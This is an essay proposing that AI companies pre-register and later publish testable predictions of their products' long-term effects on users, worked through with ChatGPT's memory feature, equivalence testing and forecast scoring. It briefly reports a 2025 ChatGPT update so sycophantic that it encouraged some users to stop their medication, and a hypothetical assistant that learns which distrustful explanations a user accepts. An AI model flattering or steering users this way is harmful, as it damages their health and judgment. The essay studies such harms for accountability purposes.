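# Pre-registering the expected long-term effects of AI products

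## What is being proposed?

The proposal is for companies to publish, before or when they release an AI product, testable predictions of how months or years of use will affect people, along with the measurements that would prove those predictions wrong. The companies would later publish the results. The idea borrows from the pre-registration of scientific studies and the tracking of medicines after approval.

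The memory feature of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can serve as an example. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the company began testing the feature in February 2024. It carries details from one conversation into the next, such as that a user has a toddler or owns a coffee shop. OpenAI opened it to free and paying users that September. In April 2025 it extended the memory to all of a subscriber's past conversations, and in June 2025 it began giving free users a lighter version. According to Gangwar's *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (2026), a new design followed in June 2026 that also revises memories over time.

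OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful context forward, follows the preferences a user has stated and stays current, and it compares its 2024, 2025 and 2026 versions on each count. All three criteria describe the chatbot rather than its effects on the user. The 2024 announcement and its updates contain little about those effects beyond the claim that ChatGPT becomes more useful the more a person uses it, with no measure of usefulness and no date for checking. Nobody appears to have publicly predicted whether a year with such a memory will leave people more or less lonely, or more or less inclined to think a problem through themselves, or stated what finding would show the prediction wrong.

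There are reasons to expect some effect, though its direction is uncertain. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to remember a user among the properties that make chatbots riskier than earlier technologies. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and supply more of them. The paper also cites research in which AI companions briefly relieved loneliness, so a company could honestly predict either harm or benefit.

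### The three duties

The proposal puts three duties on the deployer, which here means the company that offers the product to the public. (The EU AI Act usually calls this company the provider. *BMMS* (2026), a study of how far language models comply with written policies, cites the Act's rule that providers must design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI.)

The company's first duty is to predict a long-term effect, meaning a change in people that appears, or becomes large enough to matter, only after months or years of use. It also names an outcome measure, the quantity used to judge whether the prediction was right. For the memory feature, this might be the score on a standard loneliness scale after twelve months, measured in people who have the feature and similar people who don't. The second duty is to measure that quantity in real users for the full period the prediction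 covers. The third is to publish the results, including any that contradict the prediction.

Prediction, measurement and publication each do little without the others. If a company predicts but doesn't measure, it risks nothing, because nobody will check its predictions. A company that measures without predicting can decide which results matter after seeing them. If users with the memory feature report more satisfaction but fewer evenings with friends, it can publicize only the satisfaction score. A prediction removes that choice by specifying which outcomes count before anyone knows the results. Even before the results arrive, outsiders can see which effects the company considered and which it left out. Without publication, the company may learn something important about its users while the users, their doctors and the regulator do not.

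### The two borrowed practices

To pre-register a study, a researcher writes down the hypothesis, outcome measure and analysis plan before collecting data, and deposits the document in a public registry that date-stamps it. The researcher then runs the study and reports the planned analysis, whatever it shows. Other findings may be included if they are labelled as exploratory. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe the purpose as separating prediction from "postdiction", a hypothesis that someone forms or improves after seeing the data. Suppose a product has no effect, and its maker tests twenty unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, so a researcher who can choose the outcome afterwards will, more often than not, have an apparent effect to report. The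 textbook chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* explains that a registered clinical trial should therefore name one primary outcome in advance. The public date stamp matters too. *BMMS* fixed its predictions in its analysis code before the relevant runs, but says this was not a registration because no third party could verify that the record had stayed unaltered.

Post-marketing surveillance is the tracking of a drug's effects after a regulator has approved it and patients have begun to take it. It exists because the trials before approval are small and short compared with the use that follows. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. (With no cases among n people, the upper 95 per cent limit on the rate is roughly 3/n.) At that rate, ten million patients would suffer 10,000 such injuries.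 An injury that takes five years to develop will also not show up in a one-year trial, however large. Some surveillance relies on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects, which in Britain they do through the medicines regulator's Yellow Card scheme, and some consists of deliberate studies. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines surveillance as the "active, systematic, scientifically valid collection, analysis, and interpretation of data" (quoted in Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*). The FDA can require a device's manufacturer to do this work (Paragon Health Institute, 2025).

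Pre-registration tests for expected effects, whereas much of drug surveillance is a search for harms that nobody predicted. A company that measured only the effects it had predicted could miss such harms, so it also needs some open-ended monitoring.

### How it differs from what companies already do

Developers use a benchmark to score a model on a fixed set of tasks, and the score describes the model's output on the day of the test. Mitchell and colleagues want their own field, natural language processing, to move from such snapshots of text to measuring change in people, using scales that psychologists have already validated. Evaluators can learn a good deal about how a chatbot behaves by running simulated users through months of invented conversation, but, as Li and colleagues point out, simulated distress or dependence does not establish that any real person is distressed or dependent.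 The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, would like public scores for how well different AIs support critical thinking or foster human connection. Such scores would be close to the proposal if they were based on following users over time, rather than on sample conversations, which would make them benchmarks.

A system card is the report a company publishes alongside a new model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists what companies committed to include in their public reports, namely capabilities, significant limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses, and effects on societal risks such as bias. Nothing on that list requires a registered prediction about users, though a system card could easily include one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a stricter standard for reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological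 weapons. Such a report must state what evidence could have changed its conclusion and, for full credit, whether the evaluators had registered that interpretation beforehand. The proposal would apply the same practice to a product's effects on its users' lives rather than to a model's abilities.

An impact assessment sets out the harms a system might cause and what its makers will do about them. In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) argue that these assessments should not be graded on whether their forecasts came true. They rightly point out that a team that foresees a harm and prevents it has made a false forecast but done its job. This conflicts with the proposal, which does grade forecasts, but the two can coexist if the registered prediction is about the product as released, including its safeguards. For example, a team that fears users will become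 dependent and adds a limit on late-night use would predict the level of dependence with the limit in place. If the prediction were wrong, it would mean that the safeguard had failed or that the team had misjudged the problem.

Incident reports are written after something has gone wrong. Slow harms often have no single event to report, and the reports that do exist leave out everyone who came to no harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) shows both the value and the limits of such reports. It gathered 185 reports of harm to mental health, most of them involving ChatGPT, which may only reflect ChatGPT's market share. Because the accounts were brief and written afterwards, two raters reached only moderate agreement on who had been deluded (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The paper calls for prospective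 studies, which follow people forward from a starting point, to learn how common these harms are and how they relate to model releases and updates.

### Who has proposed it

No published proposal appears to join all three duties for AI products. The parts are easy to find.

Li and colleagues come closest to proposing pre-registration. They want providers to state what their safety evidence covers, including the people studied and the length of follow-up, and to include an account of sustained use for products meant for recurring advice or companionship. They also think a responsible study specifies what would count as an adverse change. They do not ask providers to forecast the result and put the forecast on a dated public record.

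*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers be required to publish the assumptions behind their safety tests and submit the justifications to outside experts, though its focus is catastrophic risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes forecasting the effects of AI and updating the forecasts with usage data, but as a task for researchers, not a duty of companies. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams advocate pre-registration for AI research in general, not for products, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for behavioural experiments on AI agents.

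Some proposals focus on measuring effects. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) adapts drug-safety monitoring to AI to detect dependency, the displacement of skills and the replacement of human company. It would keep separate baselines for different age groups, since longer sessions might be healthy in adults but a sign of dependency in adolescents. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) would extend the Yellow Card scheme to mental-health harms from chatbots. *Accountability Infrastructure* (Lubin and Gilbert, 2023) proposed that social media platforms build measures of population health and randomised trials into product development.

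The Knight First Amendment Institute has published a call for generative AI companies to issue transparency reports on how people use their products and what goes wrong. *AI Model Registries* (2024) describes official registers in which developers would enter their models before release. Such a register could also hold predictions of how a model will affect people, although its purpose is to record the models themselves.

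### The simplest case for it, and against it

The argument in favour is that the company holds the usage records and can reach the users, while outsiders mostly lack this access. Experts whom the Center for Humane Technology consulted disagreed about methods but agreed that the data their research needs is frustratingly hard to get. The company can also start measuring before a feature reaches everyone, while a comparison group is still available. In February 2024, for example, only a small portion of ChatGPT's users had memory. If OpenAI had picked them at random, kept a comparison group without memory for a year, and asked both groups a few questions at the start and the end, it would have had initial evidence of the feature's long-term effects. Once memory was open to everyone, the people without it were largely those who had switched it off, and they probably differ from other users in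 ways that would bias the comparison.

The timing matters because of the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they do not yet know what effects it will have. By the time they know, the technology is part of habits, businesses and other technologies, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this, and advised keeping technologies easy to correct and watching for mistakes.

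AI products fit the pattern, except that the software itself stays easy to change. A company can alter a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon. Other things become hard to change, such as the company's reliance on the revenue, the years of stored memories and the users' attachment to the product as it is. Some changes in people, such as never having learned a skill, may outlast the feature that caused them. If companies registered predictions, observation would start at release instead of at the first scandal, and the company would have said beforehand which result should worry it. The dilemma would remain, because an effect that takes two years to appear would still take two years to observe.

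The proposal needs predictions that can fail, but it does not need most of them to succeed. This weakens the first objection a sceptic can raise, which is that the effects are unpredictable. Prediction is indeed difficult, and according to an essay on anticipatory ethics from the Knight First Amendment Institute, it is hard to make well-grounded, falsifiable claims about the future except on very broad trends and in narrowly quantifiable domains. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, observes that many harms from AI cannot be reliably anticipated before release. But a loneliness score twelve months after release is about as narrow and quantifiable as social forecasting gets. A company that has no idea what will happen can register a wide range, so that the public at least learns that the company does not know.

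The next objection is that AI products change, both through updates and with their surroundings, while a drug keeps its chemical composition. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), a report on an interdisciplinary workshop, warns against stretching the comparison with drugs too far for this reason. If OpenAI had registered a twelve-month prediction about the memory feature in September 2024, it would have concerned a list of saved facts. Seven months later, subscribers had a chatbot that drew on everything they had ever told it. The workshop report concludes that this instability makes a study harder to design and its results harder to interpret, but not that measurement is hopeless. Much of the proposal's worth depends on how much harder these tasks become in practice.

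The last objection, probably the most serious for a voluntary scheme, is that it penalizes companies for being honest. A company that publishes an expectation that a small share of its users will grow dependent on its chatbot invites bad press and gives anyone who later sues evidence to use against it. A competitor that predicts nothing avoids both risks. Katzman and colleagues see the paper trail from impact assessments as an advantage, because regulators can use it after a harm to judge what the developers could have foreseen. A company's lawyers will see that as a reason to write down as little as possible and to keep it vague.

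## What would a registered prediction say?

The prediction that people who use ChatGPT's memory "will feel supported" is vague enough for a cautious lawyer to approve. It doesn't specify which users, by what date, on what scale or compared with whom. The company could claim it was right whether 60 per cent or 30 per cent of users said in a survey that they felt supported, since even 30 per cent would be millions of people.

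A registered prediction could be "After 12 months, loneliness among users with memory will be within 0.05 SD of the holdout." The holdout is a randomly chosen group of users who do not get the memory feature, and a standard deviation (SD) is the usual spread of scores between people. Readers can tell in advance which results would prove this prediction wrong.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for experiments that give AI to some people and withhold it from others. According to the paper, a sound claim should fit into one sentence that states the population, the kind of AI access, the human outcome, the size of the change with its uncertainty, the comparison and the period. A company can write that sentence before the study and leave only the measured figures blank. A prediction such as "Users will feel supported" omits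 nearly all of these details.

### A registration for ChatGPT's memory

The table shows what OpenAI might have deposited in June 2026, just before it released the redesigned memory. Every entry is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product version | The memory system released in June 2026, with a dated log of every later change to it or to the default model |
| Population | Adults in the United States who open their first account in July 2026 and agree to answer surveys |
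| Comparison group | A holdout without memory for 12 months, chosen at random, with enough people that 50,000 in each group finish |
| Main outcome and scale | Total score on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a 20-question survey with totals from 20 to 80 |
| Time horizon | 12 months after the account opens |
| Expected direction and size | Slightly more loneliness with memory, by 0.02 SD |
| Smallest effect that matters | 0.05 SD in either direction |
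| Analysis | Difference between the groups' average scores at 12 months, with an equivalence test; a second analysis covers only people who kept to their assigned condition |
| Publication date | 31 October 2027, whatever the result |
| Action after a bad result | If memory raises loneliness by more than the margin, OpenAI switches it off by default within 30 days and tells existing users why; if the result is unclear, it extends the study by a year |

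The version field is a log because a chatbot will change over the course of a year. Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents requires the exact model identifier, since a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. The template also allows a plan to branch if the researcher writes the branching rules in advance. OpenAI could therefore register a rule that if it replaces the memory system after seven months, it will survey everyone at that point and report those scores separately.

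Vaccaro's template also requires researchers to disclose their pilot work. This would matter here because OpenAI has been running versions of memory since 2024. If it already had data on how lonely those users became, its prediction might be closer to a report of results it had already seen, and readers would need to know that.

The population consists of new users because existing ones already have stored memories and settled habits. However, the result will provide little evidence about people who have used ChatGPT for years, and none about teenagers.

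Besides the main outcome, the guidelines for randomised trials recommend stating the smallest effect that would matter in practice. The main outcome here is an average, which doesn't show how the change is spread across users. If loneliness scores have an SD of 10 points, an average rise of 0.05 SD is half a point. Everyone might be half a point lonelier, which few would notice, or one user in twenty might be ten points lonelier while the rest are unaffected. OpenAI should therefore add a secondary prediction about the share of users whose scores rise by ten points or more. The guidelines also recommend that researchers list possible harms in advance, such as over-reliance and loss of skill, measure them the same way in both groups, and report all of them, whether or not they are statistically significant.

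The expected effect and the smallest effect that matters are different numbers. OpenAI might expect a rise of 0.02 SD and think that anything below 0.05 is tolerable. The guidelines call for the expected direction and size, and the mechanism behind them. The mechanism here might be that some users confide in a chatbot that remembers them and call their friends less often. If the company writes that down, it will know to ask about phone calls as well as loneliness, and it will learn more if its prediction is wrong.

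The usual choice for the analysis field helps a company that has predicted a small difference. Researchers compare everyone assigned to the product with everyone assigned to the holdout, whether or not they kept to the assignment, and the guidelines recommend this as the main analysis. It keeps the groups comparable but pulls the difference towards zero. Suppose memory raises loneliness by 0.08 SD in those who use it, and 40 per cent of the memory group switch it off. The measured difference shrinks to 0.048 SD, just inside the margin. Holdout members who take up a rival chatbot with its own memory would shrink it further.

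*A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* (Totton, Julious and colleagues, 2024) reports that the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, gives equal weight to an analysis of all patients and an analysis of only those who followed the treatment plan, and expects the two to agree. For an AI product's memory feature, the second analysis also has a weakness, since people who keep memory on may be lonelier to begin with. It still seems right to require both analyses.

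Scientific registrations normally stop at the analysis and its interpretation. A product registration also needs a field for what the company will do if the prediction fails, because otherwise the company could publish the failed prediction and carry on as before.

OpenAI could not settle every detail before release because it would not know, for instance, how many people would skip survey questions. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar difficulty by splitting its registration form in two. Before training a model, researchers fill in part A, which covers the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the simpler methods they will compare the model with. After training, but before looking at the test data, they fill in part B, which covers the chosen method and how they trained it. A company could likewise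 deposit everything in the table before release, then add its rules for missing answers before anyone sees the twelve-month scores.

Six doctoral students tried that form on an exercise in predicting teenage depression. Jessica Hullman and her colleagues report in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* that several had to be reminded to say specifically how they would measure success. Although the students had just been told the purpose of the form, half of them, when asked what they would have tried if their models had done worse than expected, described steps that could have spoiled the test, such as retuning the model and testing it again on the same data. A company's product team, with a launch date to meet, would probably do no better unless somebody outside checked the form when it was submitted.

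### When is a difference small enough?

The example predicts that two groups will score almost the same, which an ordinary significance test cannot confirm. Such a test measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero. If the data would not be surprising, the difference may be zero, or the study may have been too small to detect a real one. Researchers often mistake a failure to detect a difference for evidence that there is none. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in a single psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result.

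An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the true difference is at least as large as the margin unless the data rule that out. In the version Lakens describes, the researcher runs two tests, one against a difference of −0.05 SD or lower and one against +0.05 SD or higher, and treats the groups as equivalent only after rejecting both. With a 5 per cent error rate for each test, this is the same as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies wholly between −0.05 and 0.05 SD.

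Suppose that after a year the memory group scores 0.03 SD higher on loneliness. With n people in each group, the standard error of that difference is about √(2/n), and the 90 per cent interval extends 1.645 standard errors either way.

With 50,000 people per group, the standard error is 0.0063, so the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.04. The whole interval is inside the margin, so the prediction stands. It is also above zero, which means memory did make people slightly lonelier. Lakens lists this result (different from zero, yet equivalent) among the four possible outcomes of such a study, and an honest announcement would report both findings.

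With 500 people per group, the standard error is 0.063 and the interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.13. This result is inconclusive, because memory might reduce loneliness a little or raise it by more than twice the margin. An ordinary test on the same data would find no significant difference, and a careless company could announce that memory had no effect on loneliness.

No result from 500 people per group could have confirmed the prediction, because the interval would be about 0.21 SD wide and the range from −0.05 to 0.05 is only 0.10 SD wide. A registry could calculate this at registration and send such a plan back before the study began.

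The prediction fails outright only if the whole interval lies beyond the margin. With the larger groups, it would fail at a measured difference of 0.08 SD, since the interval would run from 0.07 to 0.09. At 0.045 SD the interval would straddle the margin, and the result would be unclear even with 100,000 people. This is why the invented registration covers what OpenAI will do after an unclear result as well as a bad one.

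Without a margin, the prediction would be hard to test. If OpenAI had registered only that memory "will not make users lonelier", a large enough study would refute it over a difference too small for anyone to care about. If a small study found no harm, critics could always say it had missed it. Lakens similarly complains that psychological theories rarely state what effect would be too small to support them.

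### Who should choose the margin?

Whether a study confirms or refutes the prediction depends heavily on the choice of 0.05 SD as the margin. The study of 50,000 per group would have refuted the prediction if the margin had been 0.01 SD, and the study of 500 per group would have confirmed it if the margin had been 0.35 SD.

A margin of 0.35 SD has precedent in medicine. Totton and colleagues examined 114 publicly funded British trials designed to show that a new treatment was no worse than an existing one. The median margin was 0.35 SD among the 30 that used a continuous score and gave enough detail to calculate it. Researchers running such trials accept some loss on the main outcome because the new treatment offers something else, such as fewer side effects or a lower cost. They gave a reason for their margin in 54 per cent of the trials. In another 21 per cent they gave none, although the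 documents had room for one.

Industry's record gives more cause for suspicion. Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, found that 55 of 57 industry-funded trials of this general type came out in the sponsor's favour. Generous margins may partly explain this, but companies may also run these trials mainly on drugs they already expect to pass. We can't tell from the count alone how much each contributes.

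Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis should set the margin at the smallest effect their study can reliably handle. With 100 people per group, that comes to about 0.41 SD. This is reasonable advice for a psychologist with a small budget, but it would be a poor rule for a company that decides how many users to study, because the company could widen its margin by recruiting fewer people. The European Medicines Agency requires drug companies to justify a margin on both clinical and statistical grounds, and, as Totton and colleagues note, it does not accept the difficulty of recruiting patients as a reason for a wider one. (The agency is replacing the guideline in question. Consultation on the draft, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), ended in May 2026.)

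Another approach is to ask people what they notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimetre line. Patients say they feel "slightly better" rather than the same when their rating changes by 9 millimetres, so researchers can treat smaller differences as unimportant. Researchers could do the same for loneliness by asking users after a year whether they feel lonelier, and finding the change in loneliness score that corresponds to "slightly lonelier".

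For a product on the scale of ChatGPT, though, that would probably give too wide a margin, because a shift that no individual notices can still matter across a population. Suppose loneliness scores follow a bell curve and the loneliest 5 per cent of people need help. If everyone's score rises by 0.05 SD, the share above that line grows from 5 to about 5.5 per cent. Among 100 million users, that is roughly half a million more people, so even the margin in the example looks generous.

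Statistics cannot determine how much extra loneliness is acceptable in exchange for a more convenient chatbot. The company should not be the only judge, because it earns revenue from the convenience while its users bear the loneliness. It would be better for an outside body, advised by users and clinicians, to set one margin for each outcome and apply it to every chatbot. The company should also publish the interval itself, so that a reader who thinks 0.01 SD matters can reach a different verdict from the same data.

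### Attaching a probability

A company can give each prediction a probability, which shows how confident it is and makes it possible to score its forecasts over time. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a single forecast, the score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

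Suppose OpenAI gives an 80 per cent probability that the 90 per cent interval will lie inside the margin. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time. The wording of the event has to specify whether an unclear result counts as a success or a failure. Here it counts as a failure, so a company that planned a study with 500 people per group would have to put its chance of success at zero.

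A forecaster who exaggerates gets a worse score on average. If OpenAI believes the chance is 70 per cent and says so, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it instead says 95 per cent to reassure the public, its expected score worsens to about 0.27.

One score means little, since a good forecaster can be unlucky, and a company could get good scores by predicting only what is obvious. The fairest comparison would be with outsiders who forecast the same events using only public information. If OpenAI could not beat them, either its private data would be of little use for predicting effects on people, or the company would not be using that data.

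*BMMS* gives ranges for its predictions but no probabilities, which makes it hard to judge how well the predictions did. Before the analysis, the researchers wrote down ranges for the share of rules in three legal texts that an AI assistant could obey or break in a single reply. They predicted 25 to 45 per cent for part of the EU's financial rules and found 34.4. For Colorado's AI law they predicted 10 to 25 per cent and found 22.6. For Article 50 of the EU AI Act they predicted 60 to 90 per cent and found 39.3. Two correct ranges out of three is roughly what one would expect if they had been about 70 per cent sure of each, but the miss would count heavily against their judgment if they had been 99 per cent sure.

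The failed prediction was still worth reporting because it led the researchers to see that Article 50 mostly sets requirements for how companies design their systems, even though its subject is the information those systems give people.

### A plan that lists its own awkward questions

The closest thing to a real product registration may be a measurement plan for a government system in China. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national service that ties each AI agent to a verified person or organisation without revealing the owner to the businesses the agent deals with. To trace an agent to its owner, the authorities must obtain records from two separate government agencies. The team, which includes staff of the institutions that run the service, published the plan before the public launch, then scheduled for the third quarter of 2026.

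The plan lists questions whose answers may be unflattering: what was hardest about getting agents registered, whether the designers caused that difficulty, how much misuse the operators saw, and how often the authorities traced an owner. The team also promises at least one candid account of a failure, and says that no secrecy rule will excuse leaving it out.

The paper's most useful idea is to decide in advance how to interpret a number. If the authorities rarely or never trace anyone, the service may be deterring misuse, or it may be too new or too little used to have attracted any. The paper therefore commits to not treating a low count as evidence of success. AI companies could easily do the same. For example, OpenAI could register that a small number of complaints about loneliness will not count as evidence that a chatbot's memory is harmless, since lonely people may not blame the chatbot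 or may not complain at all.

The team says that it has not used a third-party registry and that the dated public preprint serves as the deposit. This is a better record than the one behind *BMMS*, because outsiders can check what the plan said before launch. But the preprint contains no forecasts. The team asks how often the authorities will trace owners without giving an expected number, so no answer could prove the team wrong.

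The plan also gives the operators a lot of discretion over what they publish and when. It sorts every figure into one of five tiers, from already public to withheld, and some figures can appear only as a rough range, such as "more than 100,000 agents". He and his colleagues promise to name the types of data they withhold. But they set no schedule, because government review may be slow and may never clear some items. Without a schedule, nobody will be able to say that the tracing count is overdue if it does not appear.

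## Which harms would only long-term tracking find?

Suppose that 5.0 per cent of adults become depressed in an ordinary year, and that a chatbot raises the rate among its 100 million users to 5.5 per cent. (Both rates are invented.) Then 5.5 million users become depressed instead of 5 million, so the chatbot has caused 500,000 extra cases. Nobody can tell which cases those are, because depression that a chatbot brings on looks like depression that follows a divorce, and ten out of every eleven depressed users would have become depressed anyway.

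Their doctors would not notice either. A doctor with 2,000 patients who all used the product would see 110 cases in the year instead of 100, and chance alone often changes such a count by ten in either direction.

Rare injuries such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, are easier to catch. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China*, calculated that 7.71 of every 10 million vaccinated people would develop it within six weeks by coincidence. If a vaccine caused one extra case per 100,000 people, it would add 100 cases per 10 million, and a doctor who suspected the vaccine would be right about 13 times out of 14. The invented chatbot harms 500 times as many people per 100,000, but its harm is much harder to catch.

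If a product multiplies the rate of an illness by R, it accounts for (R − 1)/R of the cases among its users. That is 9 per cent for the chatbot, where R is 1.1, and 93 per cent for the vaccine, where R is about 14. Case reports can reveal the harm when this share is high, but when it is low, the evidence has to come from comparing users with similar non-users.

Drug regulators already require different evidence for rare and common harms. Under the US rule on side effects in drug trials, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a single case can be enough to suspect a drug if the event is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs, such as the severe skin reaction Stevens-Johnson syndrome. For events that are already common among the patients, the company needs an analysis showing that they occur more often in the treated group than in a control group. A review of side-effect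 reporting, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, similarly recommends studying heart disease and cancer in healthcare databases rather than in reports from doctors and patients.

The groups being compared also have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5.0 to 5.5 per cent, a study needs about 31,000 people in each group. With 5,000 in each, it would miss the effect about four times out of five.

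### Who might notice without tracking?

Tests before release would not reveal the extra depression, because they score a chatbot's replies, and the 500,000 cases might result from replies that were each unobjectionable. Incident databases would not reveal it either. They mostly collect news stories, and journalists would not report a slightly higher rate of a common illness until somebody had measured it.

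Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a more systematic kind of report. Anyone affected by an AI system could report a bad experience with it. An administrator, which might be the company, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body, would look for patterns across the reports and act on them. One model is the US system for reporting side effects of vaccines, where officials look for events that people report more often than a baseline rate. After the COVID-19 vaccines came out, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Researchers later used the accumulated reports to show that the extra risk was in younger men.

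Informal reports have worked for AI too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so sycophantic that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. The company's own tests had not caught the problem, but users complained on social media and OpenAI withdrew the update in about a week. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault was well suited to social media because it seemed to affect everybody and the examples were easy to produce and often funny.

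A depressed user has nothing comparable to post and may never connect the illness with the chatbot. If one depressed user in a hundred files a report anyway, the administrator receives 55,000 reports instead of 50,000. But a newspaper article that raised the reporting rate from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent would produce the same increase even if no more users were depressed.

The company could search its chat logs for long-term harms, but it would miss some of them. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a system called Clio that groups conversations by topic, partly to discover unanticipated uses. Such a system would find conversations about low mood, but not a user who became depressed and never mentioned it, or who stopped logging in. Logs also cover only people who use the product, which *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) compares to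 studying the effects of smoking with data on cigarette buyers alone. In practice, monitoring concentrates on acute harms such as suicide and self-harm content, partly because those are visible and expose the developer to lawsuits, according to *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a paper on AI in healthcare. Systematic monitoring of psychological outcomes after release remains rare.

Independent researchers could in principle find the effect, but they would have to either recruit about 62,000 people and keep them for a year, or compare existing users with non-users, who differ in other ways. In a US survey that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 73 per cent of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 per cent of those with a degree. Since better-educated people also tend to be healthier, a simple comparison could make a harmful chatbot look good for its users.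 A company with 100 million users can avoid both problems by choosing a holdout at random, so the case for company tracking is strongest for this kind of harm.

Even here, the case for long-term tracking depends on how the harm is spread among users. Suppose all 500,000 extra cases fell on the 5 million heaviest users. Their rate of depression would triple, from 5 to 15 per cent, and the product would have caused two in three of their cases. A study with about 140 people in each group could detect that increase, provided the researchers thought to study heavy users. But Li and colleagues warn that subgroup analyses can give unreliable findings unless they are well designed.

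### Why a harm is slow

Mitchell and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, list ten long-term effects of chatbots in four groups.

The socio-affective effects are attachment to the AI as if it were a person, and emotional reliance that displaces human relationships. The cognitive effects are the loss of skills that people hand over to the AI, and misplaced trust in its answers. The epistemic effects, which are changes in what people believe and value, include the reinforcement of delusions, a gradual convergence of political or moral views, persuasion in small amounts over many sessions, and drift in a person's goals. The clinical effects are new or worsened mental illness and compulsive use.

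Mitchell and colleagues explain why each effect is slow. A skill, for example, fades without practice, so no single session shows the loss. A detector that examines one conversation at a time can miss persuasion spread over months.

This taxonomy sorts harms by what changes in the person, but sorting them by why they are slow to appear is more useful for deciding how to detect them. Some harms build up in one person. Others show only years later, such as effects on children's development or on careers. Sometimes an early benefit fades or reverses. A harm can also affect a great many people slightly, like the extra depression, or fall on a whole group, including people who never use the product. Harms to whole groups barely appear in the taxonomy, which is mainly about users.

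The table compares five ways of finding each kind. The entries are judgments, and the reasons for those not yet discussed follow it.

| Why the harm is slow | Tests before release | Reports from users and doctors | Chat logs | Independent studies | Tracking by one company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds up in one person | Show the chatbot's tendencies | Catch severe or strange cases | Show heavier use, not lost skill | Good | Good for dependence; skill needs a separate test |
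| Shows years later | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good, but slow | Poor |
| Early benefit fades or reverses | Can mislead | Patchy | Can mislead | Good if long enough | Good |
| Slight for each, but very many affected | Poor | Poor | Poor | Possible, at great expense | Good with a large holdout |
| Falls on a whole group | Poor | Poor | Partial | Good where records are public | Mostly poor |

### Dependence, lost skill and delusion

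*The Watchtower Imperative* describes continuous monitoring after release as "uniquely capable" of observing harms that accumulate over time. This is partly right for dependency. A company can see that someone who used to log in twice a week now talks to the chatbot for three hours every night. It can also see how warning signs are spread over time. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who shows signs of depression ten times, which may be curiosity if it happens in one conversation but is more worrying over ten weekly sessions.

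The logs do not establish the cause. Li and colleagues note that if a user becomes isolated, the assistant may have contributed, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. A holdout would show whether the product as a whole increases isolation, but not which of the chatbot's behaviors was responsible, and the company needs to know that to fix the problem. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) identifies finding the cause as a general difficulty with long-term outcomes, because so much else happens in people's lives.

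The claim that only long-term tracking would find a harm is much weaker for lost skill. A person who asks a chatbot to write every email may have forgotten how to write one, or may just prefer to spend the time on something else, and the logs look the same either way. To find out, somebody has to test people without the assistant. Universities can do that without the company's permission, and schools already do it in exams. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research of this kind on satellite navigation, which can weaken people's ability to find their own way.

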